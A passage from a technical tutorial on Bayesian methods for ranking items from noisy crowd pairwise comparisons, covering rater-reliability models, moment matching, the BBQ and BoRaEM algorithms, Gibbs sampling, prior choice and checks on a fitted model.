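If Dana picks A, she confirms what we already believed. The sum of the item parameters rises from 6 to 6.27, and her mean rises from 0.80 to 0.82. If she picks C, the sum falls to 5.93 and her mean falls to 0.76. That choice gives us some reason to doubt both the earlier ranking and Dana, so we are less certain about each. In both cases B's parameter shifts a little, for the same reason that C's did before, and its mean stays at one third.

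### What a label reveals about its rater

A rater's mean rises only when η is greater than μ/(μ+ν), which happens exactly when the rater picked the item we already expected to win. When the pair is evenly matched, η equals μ/(μ+ν) and we learn nothing about the rater from the label. This would also be true without moment matching. If A and B are equally likely to win the draw, a rater with reliability ρ labels A over B with probability ½ρ + ½(1−ρ), which is ½ for any ρ, whether the rater is perfect, a spammer or completely reversed.

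"Evenly matched" here describes our belief, so it includes pairs we know nothing about. When all the α's start out equal, the first label can't change our belief about the rater who gave it. If one item's α is vastly larger than the other's, the comparison works like a gold question, and the label counts as almost a whole right or wrong answer. For comparisons in between, how much we learn about the rater depends on how confident we already are about the items.

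A label that is uninformative about its rater when it arrives can become informative later. Suppose we learn after Dana's first label that A is far better than B. The exact posterior links her reliability to the scores, so our belief about her would move to Beta(5,1) because she picked A. Moment matching breaks that link by storing the Dirichlet and the Beta separately, so our belief stays at Beta(4,1). If we had learned about A first, her label would have raised our estimate of her reliability immediately. The results therefore depend somewhat on the order in which the labels arrive.

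If a rater gives only one label, the strength of the Beta prior does not affect the item scores. The agreement weight depends only on the ratio of μ to ν, so Beta(4,1) and Beta(40,10) both give η = 0.8 for Dana's label and produce the same item scores. Knowing for certain that her reliability is 0.8 would also produce those scores. The same holds for the exact posterior, because the flip likelihood is linear in ρ and averaging over ρ leaves only its mean.

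Suppose a website collects one vote from each of a thousand visitors, and every visitor's reliability has the same independent prior. Fitting a thousand reliabilities gives the same item scores as assuming one fixed flip rate for everybody. The model can't identify careless visitors and discount their votes, and any error in the prior mean applies to every vote.

The strength of the prior starts to matter with a rater's second label. Suppose Dana picks C over A in the situation from the table. With a Beta(4,1) prior, her mean drops to 0.762, and the odds that she reports honestly fall from 4:1 to 3.2:1. With a Beta(40,10) prior, her mean drops only to 0.796, and the odds fall to 3.9:1. Her next label would count for noticeably less under the weaker prior.

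Similarly, a label leaves every item parameter unchanged when the rater's mean is exactly one half, because η then equals α_i/s. The label may still change the belief about the rater. For example, if α = (3, 2, 1) and a rater with a flat Beta(1,1) prior picks A over C, the rater's mean rises to 0.58 while the item parameters stay the same.

If every rater starts with a flat Beta(1,1) and every item with the same α, no label will ever change the parameters, even though these priors look like the most cautious choice. The rater's mean stays at one half because the pair is even, and the items stay equal because the rater's mean is one half. The cause is the ambiguity between honest and reversed crowds, which a prior mean above one half for the raters removes.

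### Reading off the ranking

Once the labels are in, the estimated scores and win probabilities are simple ratios of the α's. The probability that i really has the higher score takes slightly more work. It is the part of the Beta(α_i, α_j) distribution above one half, which is

P(θ_i > θ_j) = I_½(α_j, α_i).

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function, and the order of its arguments matters. In most statistical software, the simplest way to get the value is to take one minus the cumulative distribution function of Beta(α_i, α_j) at 0.5. (Chen, Jiao and Lin also write this probability as an integral, but they leave out the constant B(α_i, α_j) by which it must be divided. Without it, the 0.69 for α_i = 3 and α_j = 2 would come out as 0.06.)

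After Dana's label, the probability that A scores higher than B is about 0.64. The exact mixture gives 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.57 for A over C and 0.58 for C over B.

Sorting the items by α produces the ranking A, C, B. Its expected Kendall's tau, measured as the share of pairs in the right order, is the average of those three probabilities, about 0.59. Putting B ahead of C would lower it to 0.54. A random ranking would score 0.5, so a single label from a new, fairly reliable rater has raised the expected score a little. The ranking alone doesn't show how uncertain the order is, so anyone publishing it should also give the pairwise probabilities.

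Sorting items by α gives the best expected tau under a Dirichlet. Each pair contributes the probability that the ranking has it in the right order, and for a Dirichlet that probability is above one half exactly when the item with the larger α comes first. Sorting by α therefore puts every pair in its more probable order, so no ranking can do better. Items with equal α's can go in either order. Chen, Jiao and Lin prove the result by showing that swapping two out-of-order items raises the expected tau.

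For other distributions, the more probable orders of different pairs may contradict one another. Suppose the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B are equally probable. Then A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. Every ranking puts at least one of these pairs in its less probable order, so finding the best compromise means comparing whole rankings. The number of possible rankings grows from six for three items to more than 3.6 million for ten.

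Replacing the exact posterior with a Dirichlet removes any such cycles it might contain, so sorting by α gives the best ranking for the approximation. That ranking may not be the best for the exact posterior.

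## Fitting a whole data set

Dana either reported the draw or reversed it, so her label, A over B, had two possible explanations. Suppose Eli, another new rater with a Beta(4,1) prior, labels B over A. Together the two labels have four possible explanations, so the exact posterior is a weighted sum of four parts. In the table, p is the probability that A beats B.

| Dana | Eli | Weight | Factor multiplying the items' prior |
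|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Reported | 0.485 | p(1−p) |
| Reported | Reversed | 0.242 | p² |
| Reversed | Reported | 0.242 | (1−p)² |
| Reversed | Reversed | 0.030 | p(1−p) |

With n labels there can be up to 2ⁿ parts, and for the 7,898 reading-difficulty labels that number has 2,378 digits.

Even if we knew which labels the raters had reversed, the one remaining part of the posterior would be hard to work with. Its density is proportional to the Dirichlet prior multiplied by one Bradley-Terry probability per label, and the normalizing constant has no simple formula. We can instead approximate the posterior after every label, search for its highest point, or draw random samples from it.

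### Two labels that should cancel out

Swapping A with B and Dana with Eli leaves the two labels unchanged, so the exact posterior must be the same for A and B, and for the two raters. All three items have a mean score of one third. Each rater reported the draw with probability 0.727, which lowers both raters' means from 0.80 to 0.788.

Moment matching processes the labels one at a time. After Dana's label, the item parameters are 1.27 for A, 0.85 for B and 1.06 for C. Eli's label goes against that belief, so the odds that it matches the draw are 4 × 0.845/1.268, or 2.67 to 1. This gives η = 0.727 and lowers his mean to 0.788, as in the exact posterior. But the new item means are about 0.337 for B, 0.333 for C and 0.330 for A, so B ranks first and A last. If Eli's label had come first, A would have come out ahead. Dana's mean stays at 0.80 because A and B had equal means when her label was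 processed, so the disagreement lowers only Eli's mean.

The false lead arises because the Dirichlet has only one total. The probability of Eli's label is a linear function of p, so the new mean of p depends only on its old mean and variance. If A and B were the only items, moment matching would get both right and the labels would cancel exactly. With C present, the approximation makes the variance of p slightly too large, so Eli's label moves p too far.

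A difference of 0.007 hardly matters, but the effect can be much larger. Suppose ten fully reliable raters compare A with B, five prefer each, and nobody compares C. Starting from the all-ones prior, the exact posterior gives B a mean win probability against A of 0.50, whatever the order of the labels. Moment matching gives 0.53 if the labels alternate, starting with one for A, and 0.70 if all five labels for A come first.

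Later labels get too much weight because the approximate Dirichlet understates the evidence about the pair. A fully reliable label should add one to α_A + α_B. In this three-item set, it adds only about a half when the two items are nearly equal and the parameters are already large. If raters kept comparing the same two of ten nearly equal items, each label would add about a ninth. The problem is worst when comparisons concentrate on a few items. When they cover all pairs equally often and the items are nearly equal, the total grows at about the right rate.

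Chen, Jiao and Lin give no bound on these errors. They say a theoretical guarantee is hard to provide in the Bayesian setting and rely on experiments instead.

### Shuffling the labels

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the labels, run the updates from the original prior, repeat with new random orders, and average the mean scores from all the runs. For Dana and Eli, averaging the two possible orders restores the tie. Averaging also works for the ten labels, because every order has a matching order with A and B exchanged.

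Shuffling the labels is valid even if earlier answers determined which pairs the raters saw later, because the exact posterior depends on the labels and not on their order. It also takes little computation if the program stores the mean scores and one total instead of every α. Each label then changes only two of the means and the total, so if the program also keeps a running sum of the squared means, the work per label doesn't grow with the number of items.

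Averaging does not remove every error. Dana and Eli each average 0.794 over the two orders, while the exact value is 0.788. The spread between runs measures only how sensitive the result is to the order. With ten thousand labels, every run could produce nearly the same ranking and the top two items could still be hard to separate.

Each run has to restart from the prior, because a second pass that continues from the end of the first counts every label twice and makes the posterior too narrow. Expectation propagation, a more elaborate form of moment matching, can make several passes because it removes a label's old contribution before adding a new one, but it doesn't always converge.

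In *Stagewise learning for noisy k-ary preferences*, Pan, Han and Tsang (2018) counted labels more than once by copying two sets of student peer grades ten times, partly to make sure that the methods converged. That may be harmless for comparing rankings, but we couldn't trust the resulting uncertainty estimates.

Their own method, COUPLE, uses one-pass moment matching for raters who order several items at once. It breaks an ordering into stages, in each of which the rater picks the best of the remaining items. Each rater has a list of probabilities that the true best of those items is the one they place first, second, third and so on. For pairs, the list is ρ and 1−ρ, which is the flip model.

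COUPLE gives each log score its own normal distribution, so comparing A with B leaves the belief about C unchanged, which is not possible with a Dirichlet. The order of the labels still affects the results. On peer grades for 42 student posters, COUPLE's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one percentage point across repeated runs, presumably because the labels came in a different order each time.

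### BBQ: fitting all the labels together

A batch method avoids the order problem by using all the labels in every step. BBQ, the algorithm of Aczel and colleagues, applies expectation-maximisation to the coin model. Each item has an unnormalised score λ_i with a gamma prior, whose shape is a and whose rate is b. Each rater's q has a Beta(μ, ν) prior. Starting from initial guesses for all of these, the algorithm repeats three steps:

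1. For every label, compute the weight γ, the probability that the rater didn't guess, from the current scores and the rater's current q.
2. Update each rater's q to (G + μ − 1) / (n + μ + ν − 2), where n is the number of labels from that rater and G is the sum of their weights.
3. Update each item's score to λ_i = (W_i + a − 1) / (T_i + b), where W_i is the sum of γ over the labels that item i won, and T_i is the sum of γ/(λ_i+λ_j) over all the labels that involve item i. Both sums use the values from the previous round.

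The rater update is roughly the expected number of genuine comparisons divided by the number of labels, adjusted for the prior.

The item update is easier to understand as a race. Suppose each item takes an exponentially distributed time with rate λ_i to finish, and the first to finish wins. Item i then beats item j with probability λ_i/(λ_i+λ_j), as in Bradley-Terry. If we had timed the races, we could estimate an item's rate as its number of wins divided by its total racing time. The data don't include times, so the algorithm uses the expected time, which is 1/(λ_i+λ_j) per race. Races against strong opponents end sooner on average, so a win against one raises the estimate more.

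To see a round of this, we can combine the labels from Dana and Eli with Chloe's earlier label, B over C. Let the items have gamma priors with a = 2 and b = 1, and let each q have a Beta(4,3) prior. The most probable value of q is then 0.6, which corresponds to ρ = 0.8. If every score starts at 1 and every q at 0.6, each label has a weight of 0.6. The first update is

λ_A = (0.6 + 1) / (0.6 + 1) = 1.00

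λ_B = (1.2 + 1) / (0.9 + 1) = 1.16

λ_C = (0 + 1) / (0.3 + 1) = 0.77.

After several more rounds, the scores settle at about 1.03, 1.22 and 0.75. Dividing by their sum gives 0.34 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.25 for C. The raters' q values hardly change, ending at 0.596 for Dana, 0.604 for Eli and 0.610 for Chloe. Eli's q rises slightly relative to Dana's because Chloe's label supports B. The order of the labels doesn't matter because they enter only through sums.

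Like Dawid and Skene's procedure, BBQ never makes the fit worse from one round to the next. With priors included, this guarantee applies to the posterior density, although Aczel and colleagues often describe it as applying to the likelihood. The algorithm converges to a stationary point, where further updates change nothing, but this may be only a local maximum. Without the rater parameters, the likelihood has a single peak in the log scores, but it may have several when q is also estimated. It is therefore worth running the algorithm from several starting points and keeping the result with the highest posterior density.

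Gradient ascent with small enough steps also converges to a stationary point on a smooth problem like this, so Aczel and colleagues go too far when they say that gradient-based methods have no convergence guarantee. The practical advantage of BBQ is that it doesn't require choosing a step size.

### From gamma priors to a Dirichlet prior

BBQ's gamma prior on items is equivalent to a Dirichlet prior. The gamma variables λ_i all share the rate b, so the normalised scores θ_i = λ_i/Σλ have a Dir(a, …, a) prior and are independent of the total, as in the earlier proof about win probabilities.

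The labels depend only on ratios of scores, so they carry no information about the total. The posterior for θ is exactly the one given by a Dir(a, …, a) prior and the same model of rater error. The rate b only sets the units. At a stationary point, the K scores add up to K(a−1)/b, which is 3 in the example. Aczel and colleagues used a = 5 and b = 0.1 in their experiments, so their prior was Dir(5, …, 5) for any number of items.

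BBQ returns the mode (the highest point of the posterior), while moment matching estimates the mean. The two can differ a lot when there are few labels. With the all-ones prior, a−1 is zero, so an item that has lost every comparison gets a score of exactly zero, even though its posterior mean would still be positive.

One solution is to choose a larger a. Another is to find the peak of the density over the log scores instead of the scores, which changes a−1 to a in the update. This keeps the all-ones prior and gives every item a positive score. The two peaks differ because stretching a scale unevenly moves the peak of a density.

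The same approach works for the flip model. We replace γ with the agreement weight η in the rater update, which then estimates ρ. For the items, each label counts as η of a win for the item the rater picked and 1−η of a win for the other. Every label now contributes a full race to T_i, because a rater in the flip model always reports or reverses a Bradley-Terry outcome. It is best to start ρ above one half, because otherwise the algorithm may converge to a solution that ranks the items in reverse.

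BBQ finished within a few seconds on each of the eight data sets that Aczel and colleagues tried. The largest had 105,220 comparisons from 1,977 raters. On that set, the Google Research version of Crowd-BT took about 15 minutes, even though it runs in optimised C code and BBQ uses ordinary NumPy.

Speed matters because a mode says nothing about uncertainty. One way to measure uncertainty is to resample the raters with replacement, fit the model again, and see how much the scores vary. Resampling whole raters keeps each person's labels together. A thousand fits at 15 minutes each would take more than ten days on one machine. (BBQ can also give approximate intervals from the gamma distributions, without refitting.)

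### BoRaEM for the scaling model

In the scaling model, a label has probability σ(z), where z = β(r_w − r_l). BBQ's method doesn't carry over directly because this model has no separate event of guessing or reversing whose probability we could estimate. Shejole and colleagues instead give each label a hidden positive number ω, drawn from a Pólya-Gamma distribution. When ω is known, the logarithm of the label's probability is a quadratic, z/2 − ωz²/2, plus terms that don't depend on the scores or the raters.

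Expectation-maximisation needs only the average of ω, which is

κ = tanh(z/2) / (2z),

or ¼ when z is zero. The fit then becomes a weighted least-squares problem. Each label pulls z towards a target of 1/(2κ), with weight κ. If the current estimates already agree strongly with the label, say with z = 4, the target is 4.15 and there is little pull. If they disagree just as strongly, with z = −4, the target is still 4.15 and the pull is large.

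Their algorithm, BoRaEM, repeats these steps:

1. Compute z and κ for every label from the current estimates.
2. With the rewards fixed, update each rater's competence to β = Σd / (2Σκd²), where d = r_w − r_l and the sums run over that rater's labels.
3. With the competences fixed, solve a set of linear equations for the rewards, requiring them to sum to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they settle, then return to step 1.

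A rater who mostly picks items with lower rewards gets a negative β. The equations in step 3 have a unique solution if the labels from raters with nonzero β connect all the items, directly or through other items.

The formula for β can give values outside the range −1 to 1. A rater with three labels, each with d = 1 and κ = ¼, would get β = 2. If every label from a rater agrees with the current ranking, a larger β always fits better, so without the Gaussian prior on β, repeated rounds would increase it without limit.

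Like BBQ, BoRaEM guarantees that the fit never gets worse from one round to the next and that the estimates approach a stationary point. Since β and r multiply each other, alternating between them in steps 2 and 3 could get stuck at a poor solution. Shejole and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every local optimum of this inner problem is close to its global optimum, up to an error that depends on how well a single β per rater and a single reward per item can fit the targets. The theorem doesn't show that the whole algorithm finds the best fit to the labels.

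Ordinary data are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. All rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a rater with β = 1 would prefer the best item to the worst at most 55% of the time. But the algorithm rescales the rewards to a typical size of one. The theorem also assumes that raters and items appear uniformly at random, and that no rater's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A.

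This last condition conflicts with the number of labels the theorem requires. A rater whose comparisons form no loops can compare at most K−1 different pairs of K items, so M raters can make fewer than M × K comparisons in total. The constants in the proof require more than a million times M × K labels, and with that many random comparisons, loops are practically certain. Real data sets have fewer than M × K labels. The FaceAge data, in which people judged which of two faces was older, has 250,249 labels from 4,091 raters on 9,150 faces, which is about 1/150 of M × K.

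The theorem therefore doesn't explain BoRaEM's performance on real data, and the case for using BoRaEM depends on experiments. On FaceAge, it finished in under 7 seconds with almost the same accuracy as Crowd-BT, which took 138 seconds.

### Drawing samples from the posterior

Sampling methods can recover the full posterior without approximating it as a Dirichlet. Chen, Jiao and Lin rejected Gibbs sampling because the distributions were hard to sample from, but the imaginary race times solve that problem. Aczel and colleagues credit Caron and Doucet with using these times for Gibbs sampling in 2012, in Bradley-Terry models that did not include rater quality.

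Adding the coin model gives a sampler that follows the same steps as BBQ but replaces averages with random draws:

1. For each label, decide at random whether the rater followed Bradley-Terry, with probability γ.
2. For each label where the rater did, draw a race time from an exponential distribution with rate λ_i+λ_j.
3. Draw each λ_i from a gamma distribution with shape a plus the item's genuine wins and rate b plus its total racing time.
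4. Draw each rater's q from a Beta distribution, adding the number of genuine comparisons to μ and the number of guesses to ν.

We discard an initial stretch of draws and normalise the scores in each remaining draw. The probability that A has the higher score is the share of these draws in which λ_A exceeds λ_B. For the flip model, step 1 decides whether the rater reported or reversed the drawn outcome, and every label has a race time. A similar sampler works for the scaling model if we draw the Pólya-Gamma variables instead of averaging them.

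Sampling also adds error. With 10,000 independent draws, the estimated probability that A's true score is higher than B's has a standard error of about 0.005 when the items are tied. Successive draws in a chain are correlated, so a real run needs more than 10,000 to be that precise. A chain can also stay near one peak of the posterior and miss another, especially if both a ranking and its reverse are plausible. Running several chains from different starting points helps reveal this.

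Each sweep goes through the whole data set once, as a round of BBQ does, but a sampler may need thousands of sweeps. Pan and colleagues considered both Gibbs sampling and expectation-maximisation too slow for half a million preferences. BBQ's run times suggest they were too pessimistic about expectation-maximisation for pairwise labels, but sampling on that scale still takes a lot of computation.

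### Which method to use

Moment matching is most useful while labels are still coming in and the next question depends on the answers so far. Its result depends on the order of the labels, so there is little reason to keep it once collection ends. We can then refit all the labels with a batch method, and use sampling if a probability is close to a decision threshold.

| Situation | Method | Result | Cost |
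|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise labels arriving live | Moment matching | Approximate distributions for items and raters, affected by label order | One quick update per label |
| Finished data set, same approximation wanted | Moment matching averaged over shuffled orders | Mean scores with less order effect | One pass per order |
| Raters ordering several items at once | COUPLE | Approximate distributions, affected by label order | One pass |
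| Finished data set, coin or flip model | BBQ or its flip version | Posterior mode; resampling raters adds a measure of uncertainty | Seconds for about 100,000 labels with BBQ |
| Finished data set, scaling model | BoRaEM | Point estimates of rewards and competences | Seconds for about 250,000 labels |
| Close decision that needs full uncertainty | Gibbs sampling | Full posterior, with sampling error | Often thousands of passes |

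## Setting priors and checking the fitted model

Under the flip model, honest raters with one item ranking fit the labels as well as reversed raters with the opposite ranking. A fit can therefore converge smoothly and predict the labels well but still rank the items in reverse order. The prior or outside information has to determine which ranking is right.

### Reversed rankings

In the earlier example, A, B and C had scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a rater with ρ = 0.8 labelled A over B with probability 0.575. Now replace every score with its reciprocal, rescale the scores to sum to one, and replace ρ with 1−ρ. The scores become 0.19, 0.32 and 0.48, the reliability becomes 0.2, and the win probability of A over B drops from 0.625 to 0.375. The probability of the label is now

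0.2 × 0.375 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.575,

exactly as before, because taking reciprocals turns p into 1−p and the two terms of the flip formula trade places. Collecting more labels therefore doesn't help.

A Beta prior breaks the tie if its mean isn't one half. Suppose the labels have narrowed a rater's reliability down to either ρ or 1−ρ. A Beta(μ, ν) prior then favours ρ by odds of

(ρ/(1−ρ))^(μ−ν).

Under Beta(4,1), a rater with ρ = 0.8 contributes odds of 4³, or 64 to 1, in favour of the honest version. The odds multiply across raters, so three such raters contribute about 262,000 to 1. A rater with ρ = 0.2 contributes 64 to 1 in the other direction, so if most of the crowd misread the instructions, this prior will strongly favour the wrong ranking.

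Suppose plentiful labels leave two possibilities. Either A scores 0.90 and the other two items score 0.05 each, or A scores 0.03 and the other two score 0.49 each. When μ equals ν, the Beta prior on raters does not help choose between them, so the choice depends only on the asymmetry of the Dirichlet prior. An all-ones Dirichlet favours the second by about 2.8 to 1.

The scaling model has the same ambiguity, because changing the sign of every β and every reward doesn't change the label probabilities. BoRaEM's Gaussian prior on β is centred on zero, so it doesn't distinguish between the two solutions, and the direction comes from starting every rater at 0.8. Shejole and colleagues tried other starting values and found that β and −β gave identical performance, which they attribute to the symmetry. But symmetry guarantees only an equal fit to the labels. With the updates as written, a run started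 at −0.8 has the opposite signs to a run started at 0.8 at every step, and it ends with the reverse ranking. Equal accuracy would require an extra step that corrects the ranking's direction before scoring, and anyone reusing the method should check for one.

Gold questions have known answers, so they can show whether a fitted ranking is the right way up or reversed. Ana's nine right answers out of ten are about 43 million times more probable if her reliability is 0.9 than if it is 0.1. Once we know that Ana is reliable, we can orient the ranking of the items she compared, which helps us estimate the reliability of everyone else who compared them. If the project consists of separate groups with no raters or items in common, each group's ranking can be reversed independently, so each group needs its own gold questions.

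A reversed fit is usually easy to recognise because most of the estimated reliabilities are below one half and the ranking runs roughly opposite to the items' raw win rates. An item known to be excellent may rank near the bottom. We can repair the fit by replacing each ρ with 1−ρ and each score with its reciprocal, then running the algorithm again from those values.

### Choosing the Beta prior

The prior's mean m should be the average reliability we expect from the crowd, perhaps from an earlier project or a small pilot. The sum μ+ν then expresses how much we expect raters to differ, because the variance of the Beta distribution is

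m(1−m) / (μ+ν+1).

Beta(4,1) has a standard deviation of 0.16, which allows for experts, spammers and a few reversed raters. Beta(40,10) has a standard deviation of 0.06 and places nearly everyone between 0.7 and 0.9. That narrower prior might suit trained staff, but in an anonymous crowd, identifying a spammer would take many labels.

Chen, Jiao and Lin tested how much a wrong prior matters by simulating raters whose reliabilities came from three distributions. They compared their method's ranking accuracy under the generic Beta(4,1) prior with its accuracy when the prior was the true distribution.

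| True distribution | Mean reliability | Share of raters below one half |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(10,1) | 0.91 | 0.1% |
| Beta(5,2) | 0.71 | 11% |
| Beta(2,1) | 0.67 | 25% |

The two priors performed very similarly in all three cases, which is good support for Beta(4,1) as a default. However, all three crowds were honest on average and the simulated labels came from the flip model itself, so the test doesn't cover crowds where most raters are reversed or cases where the error model is wrong.

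Kendall's tau also changes little if we misjudge everyone's reliability by a similar amount, because the scores stretch or shrink but mostly keep their order. Suppose a large crowd labels A over B 57.5% of the time. If the average reliability is 0.8, A's win probability is 0.625. Wrongly assuming a reliability of 0.67 gives 0.725, and assuming 0.91 gives 0.59. All three estimates rank A first, but the choice of prior mean matters more when we need the probability itself.

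The item prior deserves a check too, and one way is to work out how often two raters should agree before we see any labels. For a randomly chosen pair, the expected agreement is

½ + 2(2m−1)²V,

where V is the prior variance of the win probability. With the all-ones Dirichlet and Beta(4,1), this gives 56%. Even with perfect raters, the all-ones prior gives only 67%. If raters in a pilot agree 80% of the time on random pairs, the items differ more than this prior expects, and a smaller α would fit better.

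Aczel and colleagues combined a Dir(5, …, 5) prior on items with a Beta(10,2) prior on q. The mean q of 0.83 corresponds to a mean ρ of 0.92, so their rater prior implies more reliable raters than Beta(4,1) does. Their item prior implies that items are fairly close in quality, and the two priors together predict only 53% agreement. Most of their data sets have 100 or more labels per item, which should largely outweigh the item prior. In a project with five labels per item, the same settings would have a much stronger effect.

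### Gold questions

Each answer to an easy gold question adds one to μ or ν. Suppose Ben answers 40 of these questions and gets 20 right. His distribution moves from Beta(4,1) to Beta(24,21), with a mean of 0.53. The odds that he reports the draw honestly are then 24 to 21, so his later labels will hardly affect the scores. If he had started at Beta(40,10), the same answers would move him to Beta(60,30), with a mean of 0.67 and odds of 2 to 1, which is far too high for someone who did no better than chance.

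Close pairs make bad gold questions, even when the organisers are certain which item is better. If each pair has p = 0.55, a fully reliable rater would typically get 22 out of 40 questions right and end up with a posterior of Beta(26,19), whose mean is 0.58, so we would mistake them for someone close to a spammer. We would need about 400 of these questions for the gap between 50% and 55% to reach two standard errors.

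If we know p, we can avoid this mistake by using the agreement weight instead of counting whole answers. For a new rater with a Beta(4,1) prior, a wrong answer on the p = 0.55 pair should lower the mean from 0.80 to 0.79, whereas counting it as a plain error would lower the mean to 0.67.

The FaceAge project used pairs with large age gaps as gold questions and removed workers who did badly on them. Easy pairs like these are good for catching careless and reversed raters but worse for measuring expertise, because a rater who struggles with close pairs may still get nearly all the easy ones right. If the goal is to measure expertise, some gold pairs should be moderately difficult, with p estimated from many trusted raters.

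Gold questions also use up part of the budget. In Aczel and colleagues' image-comparison study, each rater gave about 36 labels on average, so asking everyone 40 gold questions would have more than doubled the work.

### Letting the crowd set the prior

When most raters have answered only a few questions, we can use data from the whole crowd to learn what a typical rater is like. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of modeling raters who sort items into categories. A pooled model gives every rater the same ability. An unpooled model estimates each rater's ability separately under a fixed prior. A partially pooled model also estimates each rater's ability separately, but learns the mean and spread of the prior from the crowd. Estimates for raters with little data therefore stay near the average, while estimates for raters with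 a lot of data can move away from it.

The same idea works for pairwise labels. Suppose many raters each answer ten easy gold questions, and their scores average 80% with a standard deviation of 0.179. Even if everyone had the same reliability, luck would produce a standard deviation of about 0.126, so part of the spread is noise. For n questions per rater, the variance of the scores under a Beta prior is

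m(1−m)/n × [1 + (n−1)/(μ+ν+1)].

Setting this equal to 0.179² gives μ+ν ≈ 8, so the crowd's prior is about Beta(6.4, 1.6). The table shows the mean reliability each approach would assign to three raters, with a flat Beta(1,1) prior for the unpooled version.

| Gold answers right | Pooled | Unpooled | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 20 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
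| 36 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

After the first rater's two mistakes, the unpooled estimate of their accuracy is 0.25, so the flip model would start counting their labels as evidence for the item they rejected. With partial pooling, the two mistakes only reduce the weight of their labels. Pooling makes little difference for the raters with 40 answers.

Raters often contribute very different numbers of labels. Paun and colleagues analysed one data set in which players labelled text as part of a game. Half of the 294 players labelled 13 items or fewer, while one labelled 3,395. Across four data sets, they found that models with rater-specific structure generally did better than those without it, but that unpooled models could overfit.

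Without gold questions, we have to estimate μ and ν together with everything else. Searching for the best set of values is risky, because an optimiser can raise the posterior density without limit by making all the raters identical and letting μ+ν grow. Sampling avoids this problem, and Paun and colleagues sampled the prior's parameters along with the rest.

BoRaEM's zero-centred prior pulls raters with few labels towards β = 0, the value for a spammer, so a newcomer counts for little until their labels fit the ranking. Partial pooling would instead treat a newcomer as about as good as everyone else. If the project recruits from several places, such as a paid crowd and a group of specialists, it makes sense to give each group its own prior so that the specialists aren't pulled towards the crowd's average.

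### How much modelling the raters helps

Aczel and colleagues asked raters which of two compressed images looked more like an original. The data cover 28 items and two groups of raters. The 50 screened raters had passed tests of colour vision and of sensitivity to faint shapes, and had completed training comparisons. The other 62 were unscreened. Each group gave about 2,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs.

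BBQ was tested by resampling the raters 10,000 times, fitting each sample, and comparing the result with the ranking from the full data. In the table, "Crowd-BT" is again the Google Research version, and the last row is a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model that assumes all raters are equally reliable.

| Method | Same top item, unscreened | Kendall's tau, unscreened | Same top item, screened | Kendall's tau, screened |
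|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 61.9% | 0.856 | 99.8% | 0.913 |
| Crowd-BT | 33.2% | 0.848 | 98.6% | 0.917 |
| No rater quality | 24.3% | 0.851 | 98.9% | 0.912 |

With unscreened raters, BBQ found the same top item far more often than the other methods, but Kendall's tau hardly differed. Tau averages over all 378 pairs of items, and swapping the top two items changes only one pair, which moves tau by about 0.005. BBQ's advantage in tau over the model without rater quality is almost exactly that size. Whether this advantage matters depends on whether we want to pick the best item or rank all of them.

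These figures measure how repeatable each method's ranking is, not how accurate it is. A method that always put the same bad item first would score 100% for its top item. There was no true ranking, so the reference was the fit to the full data, apparently each method's own. One piece of outside evidence favours BBQ. The items included the original image, which ought to win, and only BBQ put it first on the full unscreened data.

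BBQ's advantage largely disappears with screened raters. Screening made a bigger difference than the choice of model. The simplest model kept its top item 98.9% of the time with screened raters, compared with 61.9% for BBQ with unscreened ones. BBQ was most useful when screened and unscreened raters were combined, where it kept its top item 99.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the model without rater quality. An organiser who can't be sure that the screening worked can therefore use BBQ as a safeguard with little downside.

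A poor model of the raters can also do harm. On the largest data set, a collection of chatbot comparisons, Crowd-BT kept its top item 85.6% of the time, compared with 97.3% for the model that ignored rater quality.

Shejole and colleagues compared their results with known answers. On FaceAge, where the answer is each person's age, BoRaEM ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly and plain Bradley-Terry 79.0%. We would expect a small gain there, because the organisers had already removed workers who failed the gold questions. On the reading-difficulty passages, BoRaEM ordered 69.6% of pairs correctly, plain Bradley-Terry 68.0% and Crowd-BT 70.0%.

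They then added artificial bad raters to FaceAge, from 10% of the original number of raters up to 80%, when they made up 44.4% of the crowd. In three separate tests, the added raters chose at random, always favoured one side of the screen, or gave inverted answers. A fourth test mixed all three kinds equally. Each added rater gave about as many labels as an ordinary one. BoRaEM and two other scaling-type methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley-Terry lost a lot of accuracy.

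Inverted answers do more damage than random ones to a method that weights all raters equally. If 44.4% of the raters choose at random, the average preference for the better item keeps 56% of its original strength. If the same number are reversed copies of the honest raters, it keeps only 11%. A model that allows negative β's can avoid this loss, but the test always had a majority of honest raters, so it didn't cover the case where the average preference is reversed.

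Rater models also need enough labels per person. In simulations with 500 raters of varying competence but none reversed, Shejole and colleagues found that methods without rater parameters did better when labels were scarce. The sparsest case had 2,000 labels, or four per rater. With so few labels, a pooled or partially pooled model is better than a separate estimate for each person.

### Checking a fit

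**Held-out labels.** We can set some labels aside, fit the model to the rest, and test how well it predicts the labels we set aside. Paun and colleagues split each rater's labels into five parts and held out one part at a time, so that there were always some labels left for estimating the rater's reliability. To score the predictions, we add up the log probabilities that the model gave to the held-out labels. These probabilities must include the rater's reliability, because we are predicting the rater's label, not which item is better.

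Predicting labels by coin toss gives a log-likelihood of −0.693 per label. For raters who label A over B 57.5% of the time, knowing that rate perfectly raises the score only to −0.682. Over 1,000 labels, the difference adds up to about 11, a likelihood ratio of roughly 80,000 to 1. Models are therefore best compared by their total scores on the same held-out labels, with plain Bradley-Terry as a baseline. This check can't replace gold questions, because a reversed fit gets the same score as the right one.

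If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the held-out labels it predicts with a probability of about 0.7 should match the raters' actual labels. If only 60% do, the model is overconfident, perhaps because its priors overstate how reliable the raters are or because it treats related labels as independent.

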